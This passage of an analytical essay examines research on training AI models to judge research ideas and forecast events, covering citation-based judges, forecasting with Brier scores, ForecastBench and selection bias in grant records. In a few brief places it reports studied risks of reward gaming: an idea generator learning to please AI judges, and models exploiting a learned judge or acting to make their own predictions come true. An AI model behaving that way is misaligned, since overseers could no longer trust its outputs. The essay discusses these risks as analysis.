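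They also tested models on shorter descriptions of 40 to 60 words. The tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, and they take this as a sign that it had learned more than superficial features. But a short description still states the topic, so the model could have relied on that. The tuned GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so its success must have depended heavily on the format or wording of the longer pitches.

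Models trained on one field also did poorly in others. Those trained on management averaged between 32% and 38% in the other seven fields, where models trained on the field being tested averaged 65%. If tuning had mostly taught the models to recognise a good idea in social science, more of that skill should have carried over to other fields.

A simple check would be to train a model on each paper's topic alone and see how well it does, or to compare papers on the same subject from different tiers. Gong and colleagues don't report either test. The management results are probably less affected than the psychology ones, because management journals overlap more in subject, so the 59.2% for management is a better guide to what this method can do than the 85.5% for psychology.

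### Confidence and changing standards

A model that knows when it is likely to be wrong can be useful even if it is often wrong, because people can check the doubtful cases. The usual measure is expected calibration error. The tester sorts predictions into groups by how confident the model was, then calculates

error = Σ (*n*_b/*N*) × |*a*_b − *c*_b|,

where *n*_b is the number of predictions in group *b*, *N* is the total number, *a*_b is the share that were right and *c*_b is the model's average confidence. A model that is 70% confident and right 70% of the time has an error of zero.

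The tuned GPT-4.1-nano's confidence was off by about 9 percentage points on average (an error of 0.092). Untuned GPT-5.5 had an error of 0.626, because it was right about a third of the time but roughly 95% confident. The most accurate tuned model in management was also poorly calibrated, with an error of 0.358, so a more accurate model is not always better calibrated. The editors' confidence did not predict whether they were right.

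Gong and colleagues found that accuracy averaged 94.6% on the tenth of predictions in which each tuned model was most confident (20 pitches per field, or 12 in management). They suggest that journals use these models for triage, acting quickly on confident predictions and sending the rest to reviewers. The danger is that a model's confidence applies to the journal tier it predicts, not to the quality of the idea. A model could correctly predict, with high confidence, that good journals will ignore a small-language project even if the idea is good.

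Four tuned models voting together showed a similar pattern. All four agreed on 51 of the 120 management pitches and were right on 36 of those, including all 14 from the top tier. A unanimous "exceptional" may still be wrong, because the models also agreed on the wrong answer for 15 pitches from lower tiers.

The records also go out of date. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the 2025 papers, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent ones. The model trained on older papers answered "exceptional" about 50% too often, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards at the top journals. Changing fashions and the smaller number of examples (3,368 instead of 4,479) could also have contributed. The model still beat the editors' vote, which means that much of what it learned from the older records still applied at least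 five years later.

### Learning from citations

Citations are another kind of record, kept by a field as a whole instead of by its journals. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to test research taste this way, used what it calls citation velocity. For each paper, the benchmark fits a straight line to the number of citations over the first 15 months,

citations(*t*) = *a* + *bt*,

and ranks papers by the slope *b*. Its developers chose 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, removed the results, and asked models which of two projects to pursue. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the ranking poorly, even when told that citations were the only goal.

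With 38 papers, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.16, so the study could have missed a modest amount of skill. It also had no human comparison. Every paper in the set had been published and cited at least 20 times, so the result can't show whether the models could spot a project that was going to fail.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in a much larger study, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They built 720,341 pairs of research papers posted online up to 2024. The two papers in each pair came from the same narrow field and roughly the same time, but one led the other by at least eight citations and at least 30%. About 83% of the pairs were from physics.

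They trained a learned judge to predict which paper had more citations, using reinforcement learning. The judge reads both titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning and picks a paper. It does this eight times for each pair, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training then compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

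If three of the eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.3 and each wrong one about −0.8, and training makes the reasoning in the right attempts more likely. If all eight attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that pair.

The researchers tested the judge on 1,000 new pairs of papers with larger gaps in citations, and counted an answer as correct only if the judge chose the right paper in both orders. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%, and a 4-billion-parameter one from 58.1% to 77.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without any training on citations. Its 1.1-point gap with the larger trained model is too small to mean much on 1,000 pairs, and on computer science papers GPT-5.4 scored higher, at 87.5% to 83.5%. Training therefore made a small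 model about as good as a leading one, but didn't clearly make its judgement better.

Some of the other gains in the paper are less impressive than they look. One tiny model went from 5.3% to 61.9%, but random guessing would have scored 25%. The model must have been choosing mostly by position before training, and much of its gain came from no longer doing so.

Models could have remembered how often well-known papers were cited, so Tong and colleagues also tested the judge on 904 pairs of papers from 2025. The larger model improved from 71.7% to 83.1%. It also improved from 69.6% to 81.4% on papers that came out after its base model was released, a gain that memory can't explain.

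The researchers also tried to rule out fame and topic as explanations. In one test, both papers in a pair shared an author, and in another they covered closely related topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points. This is stronger evidence against the topic explanation than anything in the study of journal tiers. Biology papers from a different website were harder, and the larger model improved only from 65.0% to 70.6%, a gain of nine pairs out of 160.

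These scores are much higher than the ones on *TastyBench*, probably because the task was easier. The papers in each pair had very different citation counts and could come from different parts of a field, while *TastyBench* used papers on one narrow subject. The judge also read full abstracts, which usually include the findings. Predicting how a field will react to a finished result is a kind of judgement, but a funder has to choose before there are any results.

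### Training an idea generator on the judge

Tong and colleagues then used the 4-billion-parameter judge to train a generator of research ideas. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes several proposals for follow-up work. The judge compares every proposal with every other, and each proposal's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. This avoids the difficulty of scoring an idea on its own.

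After training on 4,000 papers, the larger generator produced ideas that beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. Its win rate against three leading models rose from 30.3% to 54.2%, but it still lost to Gemini 3 Pro more often than it won.

The same three leading models graded these ideas by predicting which would get more citations. No person judged the ideas, and nobody carried them out. The models had been right on 84.4% of pairs of real papers, but that doesn't show they can judge abstracts for studies nobody has done. The generator may have learned to write abstracts that AI models tend to pick.

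One of the paper's comparisons supports this suspicion. When Tong and colleagues used an ordinary untrained model as the judge, the generator still beat its earlier version 73.0% of the time. So nearly three quarters of the generator's improvement over an even split didn't need information about citations.

### Why reinforcement learning worked on citations

Gong and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with written reasoning, which reached 40.3% on the management pitches, compared with 55.0% to 59.2% for direct fine-tuning. They suggest that this kind of judgement is tacit, like recognising a face, and that putting it into words makes it worse. In a separate test across all eight fields, GPT-5.5 did no better when it reasoned at length than when it answered at once.

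The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Tong and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with no training, while Gong and colleagues compared it with direct fine-tuning. In management, reinforcement learning also beat the untrained models' average of 31.1%. Direct fine-tuning might have done better than reinforcement learning on citations, but Tong and colleagues don't report trying it.

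Choosing between two papers also suits reinforcement learning better than choosing among four tiers. If a model is right half the time, more than 99% of groups of eight attempts will contain both right and wrong answers, so the model can learn from nearly every pair. But a model that never rates a paper "limited" will never be right about a limited paper, which leaves no correct attempt to reinforce. Gong and colleagues gave the model hints on questions it kept getting wrong, which should have reduced this problem. Direct fine-tuning avoids it by showing the model the right answer.

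Their reward may also have done some harm. It gave 1 for the right tier, 0.3 for a neighbouring tier and nothing otherwise. If a model can't tell which of the four tiers is right, answering "exceptional" scores 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.325 on average. Answering "strong" scores 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.40, because "strong" has a neighbour on each side. The reward therefore favoured the middle tiers when the model was uncertain, but the test gave no credit for near misses.

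Tong and colleagues also had about 160 times as many examples. The number of examples matters more in reinforcement learning, because the model learns from each attempt only whether one answer was right. Any of these differences could explain the results, and only training both ways on the same records would show which matters. Until then, the failure in management is weak evidence that reasoning in words damages judgement.

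### Learning a field's fashions

The main objection is that journals and citations record what people in a field liked, so a model trained on them learns the field's fashions along with its standards. Gong and colleagues accept that their models may inherit known biases towards incremental research and established schools of thought. Good calibration doesn't remove these biases, since a model can predict biased judgements with justified confidence.

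Journal decisions and citations fail in different ways. A journal's decision comes from a few people, before the wider field has reacted. Gong and colleagues still prefer it to citations, which build up over years and depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. But citations reflect many more people's opinions and show whether anyone found the work useful. They can't be an independent check on journals, however, if publication in a famous journal attracts readers, because the journal's decision then helps produce the citations that would confirm it.

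Citations also favour work that catches on quickly. The 2025 papers in Tong and colleagues' test had between about 7 and 18 months to collect citations. In one example, the judge correctly chose a paper on a training algorithm over one on artificial training data, partly on the grounds that methods for producing data go out of date quickly. This is a sensible way to predict popularity, but it doesn't depend on whether the algorithm is any good.

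The citation judge also improved at predicting two things it hadn't trained on: reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference (from 76.8% to 88.5%) and attention in the news and on social media (from 78.1% to 86.3%). Tong and colleagues see this as evidence of general scientific taste. It could equally be evidence of a general sense of what gets noticed, and the improvement on media attention makes that explanation plausible.

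A model that reproduces a field's average opinion can still be useful, because it is more consistent than a single reviewer and perhaps more consistent than the institution whose records it learned from. The journals may have misjudged some of the management papers that the best model got "wrong", but a test scored against the journals' decisions can't show that.

The objection is strongest where a funder most needs help, with proposals that are good for reasons the field has overlooked. The model will tend to repeat the field's mistake on these proposals. If the funder used it to make decisions, those decisions would also shape the records that train the next model. A funder could reduce the risk by using the model only to find proposals where its ratings differ from the reviewers', then reading those more closely.

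### Grants, law and medicine

Grant-making seems an obvious place to try the method, but the records are hard to get. Journals publish the papers they accept, and rejected papers often appear elsewhere, but funders usually keep rejected applications and reviewers' scores confidential. Thelwall, Yusuf and colleagues tested untuned models on British applications. They had to work inside a secure system with no internet access and saw only two sections of each application. The best model's scores had an average correlation of 0.14 with individual panel members' scores, compared with 0.38 between panel members. The panel members had seen the reviewers' scores first, which probably made them agree more with each other.

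Sweden is an exception, because the public has a right to see official documents. Thelwall and colleagues used this right in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) to study 142 applications for medical fellowships from 1994. The best correlation with experts' scores was 0.33, for a model that read only titles and summaries, and it fell to 0.24 when the same model read the full text. These figures are imprecise because the sample is small. The models weren't tuned on past decisions either, so neither study shows what a funder's records could teach. The Spanish funder la Caixa already uses language models to pick out weak proposals, and people then check those proposals quickly.

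*Funding the Frontier* (2025) trains a model on the abstracts of past grants to predict results such as patents. These results don't depend on reviewers' opinions of the projects, but the data cover only projects that got funding.

Gong and colleagues suggest extending their method to venture capital, hiring, law and policy. Legal records have the advantage of including corrections as well as decisions, because higher courts sometimes overturn earlier rulings. A model trained on appeals would still learn what senior judges think, which may not be what is just. Medical records may show what happened to a patient after the doctor's decision, so developers could train a model on the patient's recovery as well as on what the doctor chose.

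## Training on outcomes that arrive late

Journals and funders record what people chose, but some records also show what happened next. An election produces a winner, a drug trial succeeds or fails, and a funded project eventually produces results or doesn't. These outcomes come too late to help the people who had to decide, but a developer can still use them to train a model by asking it the same question as of a date before anyone knew the answer.

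In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) freeze a collection of news articles at a chosen date and use software to write a yes-or-no question about something that should be settled in the following days or weeks. The model in training reads only articles from before that date and gives a probability. A separate model then determines the outcome from later news, without access to the forecast. The forecast's score becomes the reward, and training makes the reasoning behind better-scoring forecasts more likely.

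One training run can use thousands of past events with no wait for their outcomes, provided that they happened after the model's original training text was written.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Most of these experiments use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the result:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the probability the model gave, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a bill has a 70% chance of passing. Three possible answers would score as follows:

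| Answer | If the bill passes | If it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

For any event, the honest answer gets the lowest average score. If the true chance is *q*, the average score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Many other scores lack this property. If the score were the absolute difference between *p* and *y*, then for an event with a 70% chance, answering 70% would score 0.42 on average and answering 100% would score 0.30, so training would teach the model to exaggerate.

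A good scoring rule can still reward the wrong forecasts if the training method distorts the scores. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) found this problem with a common method that divides the rewards on each question by their standard deviation. Suppose a type of event happens nine times in ten, and a model always forecasts 90% in one attempt and 100% in another. Over ten questions, the 100% forecast scores better by 0.01 nine times and worse by 0.19 once, so it is worse overall. Dividing by the standard deviation makes all ten differences the same size, so the nine gains outweigh the one loss. With the division, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 8% without it.

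### Models trained on resolved questions

*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), an early experiment, trained two 14-billion-parameter models to prefer whichever of their own forecasts had come closer to the actual result. Accuracy improved by 7–10% over both the original models and copies trained on the same material with randomised results, so the gain came from the real outcomes.

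Later experiments used reinforcement learning. Both studies by Turtel and colleagues gave the model news collected in advance, while *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let the model search for its own evidence during training.

| Experiment | Parameters | Training questions | Brier score on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 14 billion | 110,000, of which software wrote 100,000 | 0.215 before training, 0.190 after |
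| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 32 billion | 5,120 | 0.247 before, 0.179 after |
| Afifi and colleagues, 2026 | 35 billion | 2,113 | 0.254 after (Claude Opus 4.5: 0.256) |

The rows aren't comparable, because the questions differed in difficulty. In the 2025 study, the trained model combined seven answers per question and beat OpenAI's much larger o1 (0.202) but not the betting market's price (0.151). The 2026 model beat a model seven times its size, which scored 0.211. Afifi and colleagues summarise a 2026 study in which Jeen and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 questions. The trained model scored slightly better than Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Training raised its score by seven points on the scale used by the forecasting site Metaculus when it had research notes to read, and by three when it didn't.

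Every model Afifi and colleagues tested scored slightly worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question. The market price scored 0.189 on the same questions. They had deliberately hidden the price from the models, because models that can see it mostly copy it, and had kept only questions on which the market was undecided. They present their result as a win over the leading models they tested, but under these conditions training made a small model about as good as a large one, and neither gave useful forecasts.

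A better Brier score also doesn't have to mean better judgement. A forecaster who says 95% about events that happen 70% of the time gets an average score of 0.27. If she learns to say 70% instead, her score improves to 0.21, although she still favours the same side on every question. Much of the gains above may come from better calibration of this kind, since the 2026 training by Turtel and colleagues halved the model's calibration error on the Metaculus questions. Better calibration helps someone who needs to know how far to trust a forecast, but it wouldn't help a funder rank proposals, because the order would stay the same.

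There is some evidence that models learned more than to make less confident forecasts. In a simulation, the 2025 model placed a one-share bet on every test question where its forecast differed from the market price, and it would have earned a return of over 10%. Its forecasts therefore probably contained some information that the price did not reflect, although the simulation assumed that the model could always trade within a cent of the last quoted price.

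### AI against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench is the main public comparison of AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, slightly earlier than projected.

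The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for this comparison in 2024, and it uses statistical adjustments to compare them with AI answers to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute lists the same problem among its caveats. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that if enough systems enter, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

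Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, which no AI had done before. But these questions come with the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026 and found none that beat the price after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A forecaster could therefore have reached the top of the ranking on these questions by copying the price.

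Live tournaments avoid the stale baseline because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. In the latest result, from 1 December 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck (*p* = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually.

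Results in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, look similar. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people came first and second in spring 2026 and an AI came third. An interim table in de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) shows a bot leading the summer round as of 20 August, with bots holding three of the top five places.

AI has roughly matched the best human forecasters on short-range public questions but hasn't clearly passed them. Training on human-produced data may be capping its accuracy, or there may be little left to predict. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who are sceptical of claims about superhuman AI, argue that much of the remaining error in forecasting elections and similar events is irreducible, and that trained people are already near the limit. If they are right, no training signal would make models much more accurate. If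 AI becomes much more accurate than the best human forecasters over the next year or two, both explanations will look wrong.

We also can't tell from the standings how much training on outcomes contributed. Cassi's system writes sub-questions, searches for recent news and combines several models' forecasts. Torchcast, whose entries lead ForecastBench's preliminary table, uses commercial models alongside some it trained itself.

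### Predicting research results

Forecasting elections is some way from choosing research projects. A closer test is whether models can predict how a study will turn out.

In 2024, Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues published BrainBench, a test in which models had to tell a real neuroscience abstract from a copy with the result changed. The models picked the real one 81% of the time on average, and neuroscientists 63%. This was an early sign that models could absorb patterns in a literature too large for anyone to read. But scientists write abstracts after they know the results, so the unchanged sentences may have contained hints that a funder wouldn't have before a study is done.

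*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) removes some of those hints by describing two competing ideas in AI research and asking which works better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time did no better than guessing, even with a tool for finding related papers. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on earlier results and given the same kind of tool was right 77% of the time. On language-processing ideas it scored 64%, while human experts scored 49%. Published comparisons are probably too easy, because papers usually report that the new idea beat the old one. On unpublished projects the system was right 64% of the time, which is a better estimate of its accuracy in practice.

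Two later studies also found that records of results help. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models trained on public leaderboards matched or beat leading models at comparing ideas. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records of AI experiments. Giving models knowledge drawn from past experiments raised the rank correlation between their predictions and new results by 0.27, and could help more than switching models or allowing more reasoning. The records took over 171,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, or about 65 hours each, which is expensive for a training example but far cheaper and quicker than a research grant.

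Results are less encouraging for science as a whole. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu et al., 2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances into questions about the future. In 79% of cases, GPT-5.4 correctly picked which of four possible methods would lead to an advance. It was right only 49% of the time, about the same as guessing, when asked whether a specific advance would happen by a given date. Its predicted dates were too late by an average of nine and a half months.

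The yes-or-no result may partly reflect something other than poor foresight. The false statements were altered versions of real findings. For example, one study found that a drug enhanced the effect of opioids in mice, and the false statement was that it didn't. GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on events from before its training text ended, some of which that text presumably covered, so the test is a poor measure of how well the model predicts.

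In *ForeSci*, Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a funder's problem. They wrote 500 tasks about AI research, such as finding the main bottleneck in a field or ranking projects for a team, and let systems use only papers from before a cutoff date. They then compared the answers with what researchers did next. With GPT-5.2, agents that searched the papers scored 0.636 to 0.648 for matching later developments, compared with 0.619 for the model without papers. Searching raised the estimated persuasiveness of the answers two to three times as much as it raised this score.

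Many of the agents cited the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One noted that methods for evaluating robots and other physical systems were immature, and therefore ranked work on them last. The reference answer ranked that work first because the immature methods were holding the field back. Tian and colleagues call this drift, and found that agents also mistook symptoms for causes, recommended the wrong kind of action, and chose goals that were too broad or too early. Adding a check between the evidence and the decision, such as making the agent separate causes from symptoms, improved the match with later research by 0.028, a small gain that required no training.

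A reader who sees only the citations would miss this kind of error, so a funder shouldn't assume that a well-sourced recommendation is sound. The scoring rewards a model for predicting where the field went, even if researchers neglected a better idea. Citation counts have the same problem, as does *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), which also uses later publications as feedback.

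### Leaks, luck and long waits

Later information is hard to keep from a model that is forecasting past events. Websites update old articles without changing the date, and search engines sometimes get dates wrong. Afifi and colleagues block prediction-market sites, remove search results and lines of text from after the question was asked, and have another model check each remaining page. The choice of questions can also leak the answer. Suppose a developer in 2026 collects resolved questions of the form "Will this happen before 2030?" All of them resolved early because the event happened, so a model can learn to answer yes without knowing anything about the events. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested only on questions whose original closing date had passed.

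The safest method is to train on questions about events that haven't happened yet, as *FutureWorld* (2026) does with a continuous stream of live questions. The answers can't leak because they don't exist yet, but each reward arrives only once the outcome is known.

Each question has only one outcome, so a forecast can score well by luck. In an example from Afifi and colleagues, the trained model had to estimate, as of 11 June 2026, the probability that Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. After the filter blocked pages the model tried to open, it searched for Trump's positions in the 2024 campaign and reasoned as though that election were still to come. It answered 20%, there was no meeting, and the forecast earned an excellent Brier score of 0.04. In training, rewarding that score would have reinforced reasoning that was two years out of date.

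It takes many questions to distinguish a forecaster's skill from luck. If events have a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 60% will score better than one who correctly says 70% on three questions in ten. It takes about 340 such questions before the better forecaster's average lead is twice its standard error. News supplies that many questions, and software can write 100,000 more, but no one can generate finished research projects in the same way.

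Outcomes that take years to arrive pose a different problem. The questions in these experiments resolve within days, weeks or at most about three months, but a research grant may need five years. A developer could ask a model about a grant awarded in 2021 and score the answer against a result from 2026, but if the model's training text runs to 2025, it already covers four years of what happened after the award. Models trained only on older text avoid this problem, but so far they are weak. Starting with today's grants instead would delay the first rewards until 2031, when the model would be long obsolete.

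When a question won't be resolved for years, people tend to judge forecasts by whether they agree. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasting systems whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The systems gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. This agreement is reassuring only if the forecasts don't all share the same mistake, which nobody can check before 2040.

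### Results that nobody sees

Success at forecasting may not carry over to funding, mainly because a grant decision determines which results will exist, whereas an election has a winner whatever anyone forecast.

Suppose a funder receives 800 conventional proposals and 200 unconventional ones, such as the small-language project. It funds 240 of the conventional proposals and 10 of the unconventional ones, and 6 of those 10 succeed. That is a 60% success rate, but it may not hold for all 200 unconventional proposals, because the ten were chosen by a cautious panel. The true rate could be anywhere from 3% (6 out of 200), if the other 190 would all have failed, to 98%, if they would all have succeeded. Collecting ten more years of the same records wouldn't narrow that range.

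A model trained on these results can learn which funded projects did well. It might learn, for example, that the panel overrates famous applicants. But training never rewards it for spotting a good proposal that the panel rejected, because there is no result to score its prediction against. It has to judge such proposals by their resemblance to funded ones, or by what it learned from human text.

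Asking the model to forecast "If we fund this project, will it succeed?" doesn't solve the problem, because the answer is known only for projects the panel funds, and the panel funds projects in which it has seen something promising. A model could score well by predicting the success of projects that panels like, and still be badly wrong about what would happen if the funder changed its policy.

The reliable remedy is to fund some rejected proposals at random. Suppose the funder picked 19 of the 190 by lottery and 8 succeeded. That would suggest a success rate of about 42% among all the rejected unconventional proposals, give or take 11 percentage points (one standard error). The estimate would be rough, but the panel's preferences wouldn't distort it. However, the funder would have to spend money on projects its own experts advised against. Following rejected applicants who found money elsewhere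 is cheaper, but those applicants had to impress another panel, which may have had the same preferences.

The remedy costs much less in computing experiments. A laboratory can run a sample of the ideas its researchers thought unpromising, and its logs then contain the failures and surprises that journals leave out. This is a good reason to expect outcome training to improve judgement about AI research sooner than judgement about medicine or policy.

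### Letting reality settle the reward

In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) propose a way to train on late results without waiting for all of them. A model would express its reasoning as claims that real events could eventually confirm or refute, with a probability attached to each. A learned judge would estimate how each claim will turn out and reward the model immediately. Developers would retrain the judge only on real results as they arrived, which is supposed to keep it accurate.

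Reddy M and Karmakar tested part of this idea by training a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to write short programs. A judge scored the programs by their appearance, without running them. The researchers then ran the programs to see how good they were.

| Source of the reward | Real score at the end of training |
|---|---|
| A learned judge that never changed | 0.063 |
| The same judge, updated with another AI model's opinions | 0.288 |
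| The same judge, updated by running 10% of the programs | 0.397 |
| Running every program | 0.460 |

Checking a tenth of the programs preserved most of the benefit of checking them all, and real results worked better as a training signal than a second model's opinions. These figures come from a single run of each version. The gap between the judge's estimates and the real results was meant to show when the model was exploiting the judge, but it had almost no correlation (0.06) with the amount of exploitation.

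The experiment was also much easier than the problems it is meant to address. Running a program shows within seconds whether it works, so the researchers could correct the judge every 25 training steps. With grant proposals, they might have to wait years to correct the judge, and in the meantime a model could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The researchers could also run any program, including ones the judge had scored badly, whereas a funder doesn't find out how the proposals it turns down would have worked out.

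Reddy M and Karmakar write that reality "cannot be gamed, only predicted", but their own list of risks contradicts this. It includes models that commit only to easy claims and models that act to make their predictions come true. The New York physician who spread typhoid with his hands would have received a perfect reward for predicting it. A model that recommends projects for funding could also help its predictions come true, though less dramatically, because money and attention help projects succeed.

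The full proposal is untested in open-ended research and has little existing practice to build on. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that none of those built on language models had an externally validated check inside its working loop. Reddy M and Karmakar suggest starting where results come quickly and automatically, such as software performance and automated biology laboratories. A funder trying the method would also need to fund some rejected proposals, chosen by lottery.

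## Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to judgement

Mathematics and programming problems provide a quick score for every attempt, which a funder's records do not. If the reasoning a model learns from these problems also improves its choices between grant proposals, the shortage of real outcomes matters much less. Amodei expects skills to carry over in this way but gave no measurement of how much they do.

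Skill at checkable tasks could plausibly carry over to some parts of a decision. A model that has learned to solve hard problems has practised breaking a question into steps, noticing contradictions and giving up on an approach that isn't working. Someone assessing the small-language project could use those skills to work out whether the budget covers enough speakers, or whether the timetable leaves a year for building the dataset. It's less clear that they help in deciding how much a neglected language matters compared with a quicker result, because training on mathematics problems doesn't reward a model for getting that right. Extra reasoning raised Fable 5's score on TASTE, but the result rests on too few pairs to settle much.

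Some researchers argue that training with verifiable rewards adds no new ability even in mathematics, and only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already give.

### What the base model could already do

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training on mathematics, code and visual problems. The version before training is the base model. They measured coverage, which counts a problem as solved if any attempt works. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *k* attempts include a success is

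1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model can become more accurate while its coverage falls. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model much better at one of them but removes its small chance of solving the other:

| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First problem, one attempt | 20% | 90% |
| Second problem, one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average with one attempt | 11% | 45% |
| Average with 256 attempts | 99.7% | 50% |

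Yue and colleagues found that, in every family of models they tried, the trained models did better with one attempt but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva problem set, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

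With that many attempts, a model might reach the right number through bad reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved from a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The results for code are similar, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

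They also found that the base model already gave a fairly high probability to most of the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems. Raising the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's didn't close the gap. Training a small model on a stronger model's solutions did increase the small model's coverage, presumably because those solutions contained methods it would hardly ever have tried.

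The likely reason is that, as with the journal tiers, training can reinforce only the correct answers a model produces. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight attempts has a 0.8% chance of including a success, so the model almost never learns from that problem. If it solves the problem once in ten attempts, the chance is 57%. Most of the learning therefore happens on problems the model can already solve fairly often.

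### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would take a model beyond what its base version could do. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ProRL* by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Coverage grew most where the starting model had been weak. On some mathematics tests, where it was already strong, coverage stayed level or fell, as Yue and colleagues had found.

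More recently, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argued that training can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model if it follows a curriculum, with problems in a helpful order. A model that solves a hard problem only once in 1,000 attempts may first learn an easier version, and that skill may raise its success rate on the hard problem to one in ten. The model then succeeds often enough to start learning from the hard problem. By repeating this process, it could improve far beyond where it began.

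So the 2025 result probably describes short training runs on narrow sets of problems better than it describes reinforcement learning in general. AlphaGo Zero had already shown that reinforcement learning can produce abilities the system didn't start with, at least where every attempt gets a clear score.

The dispute matters less for judgement than it might seem, because coverage is an odd way to measure a choice between a few options. Suppose a model picks the small-language project 20% of the time. In ten attempts it has an 89% chance of picking it at least once, but that doesn't help the funder, who can't tell which of the ten answers to believe. Where verification is sparse, the first answer or the most common one is what counts. Training that added no new abilities would still be very useful there, as long as it made the model pick the better option more often.

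None of these experiments shows whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to judgement. Yue and colleagues tested models on the same kind of task they were trained on, either mathematics or code. But their result suggests a risk. If training on checkable tasks also makes answers less varied elsewhere, a good but unusual opinion could disappear from the model's answers, much as it does at a low sampling temperature.

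### Work that people grade

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced a broader test in *Remote Labor Index*. It uses freelance projects that clients had paid for, and an agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

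No automatic check can determine whether a client would accept an animation or a floor plan. An improvement this large in 13 months is therefore strong evidence that models are getting better at work outside mathematics and code, but weaker evidence that training on checkable tasks caused the improvement. Developers also train models on expert examples, human preferences and written marking schemes, and they don't publish the proportions. Some of the gain may come from training on work very similar to the test.

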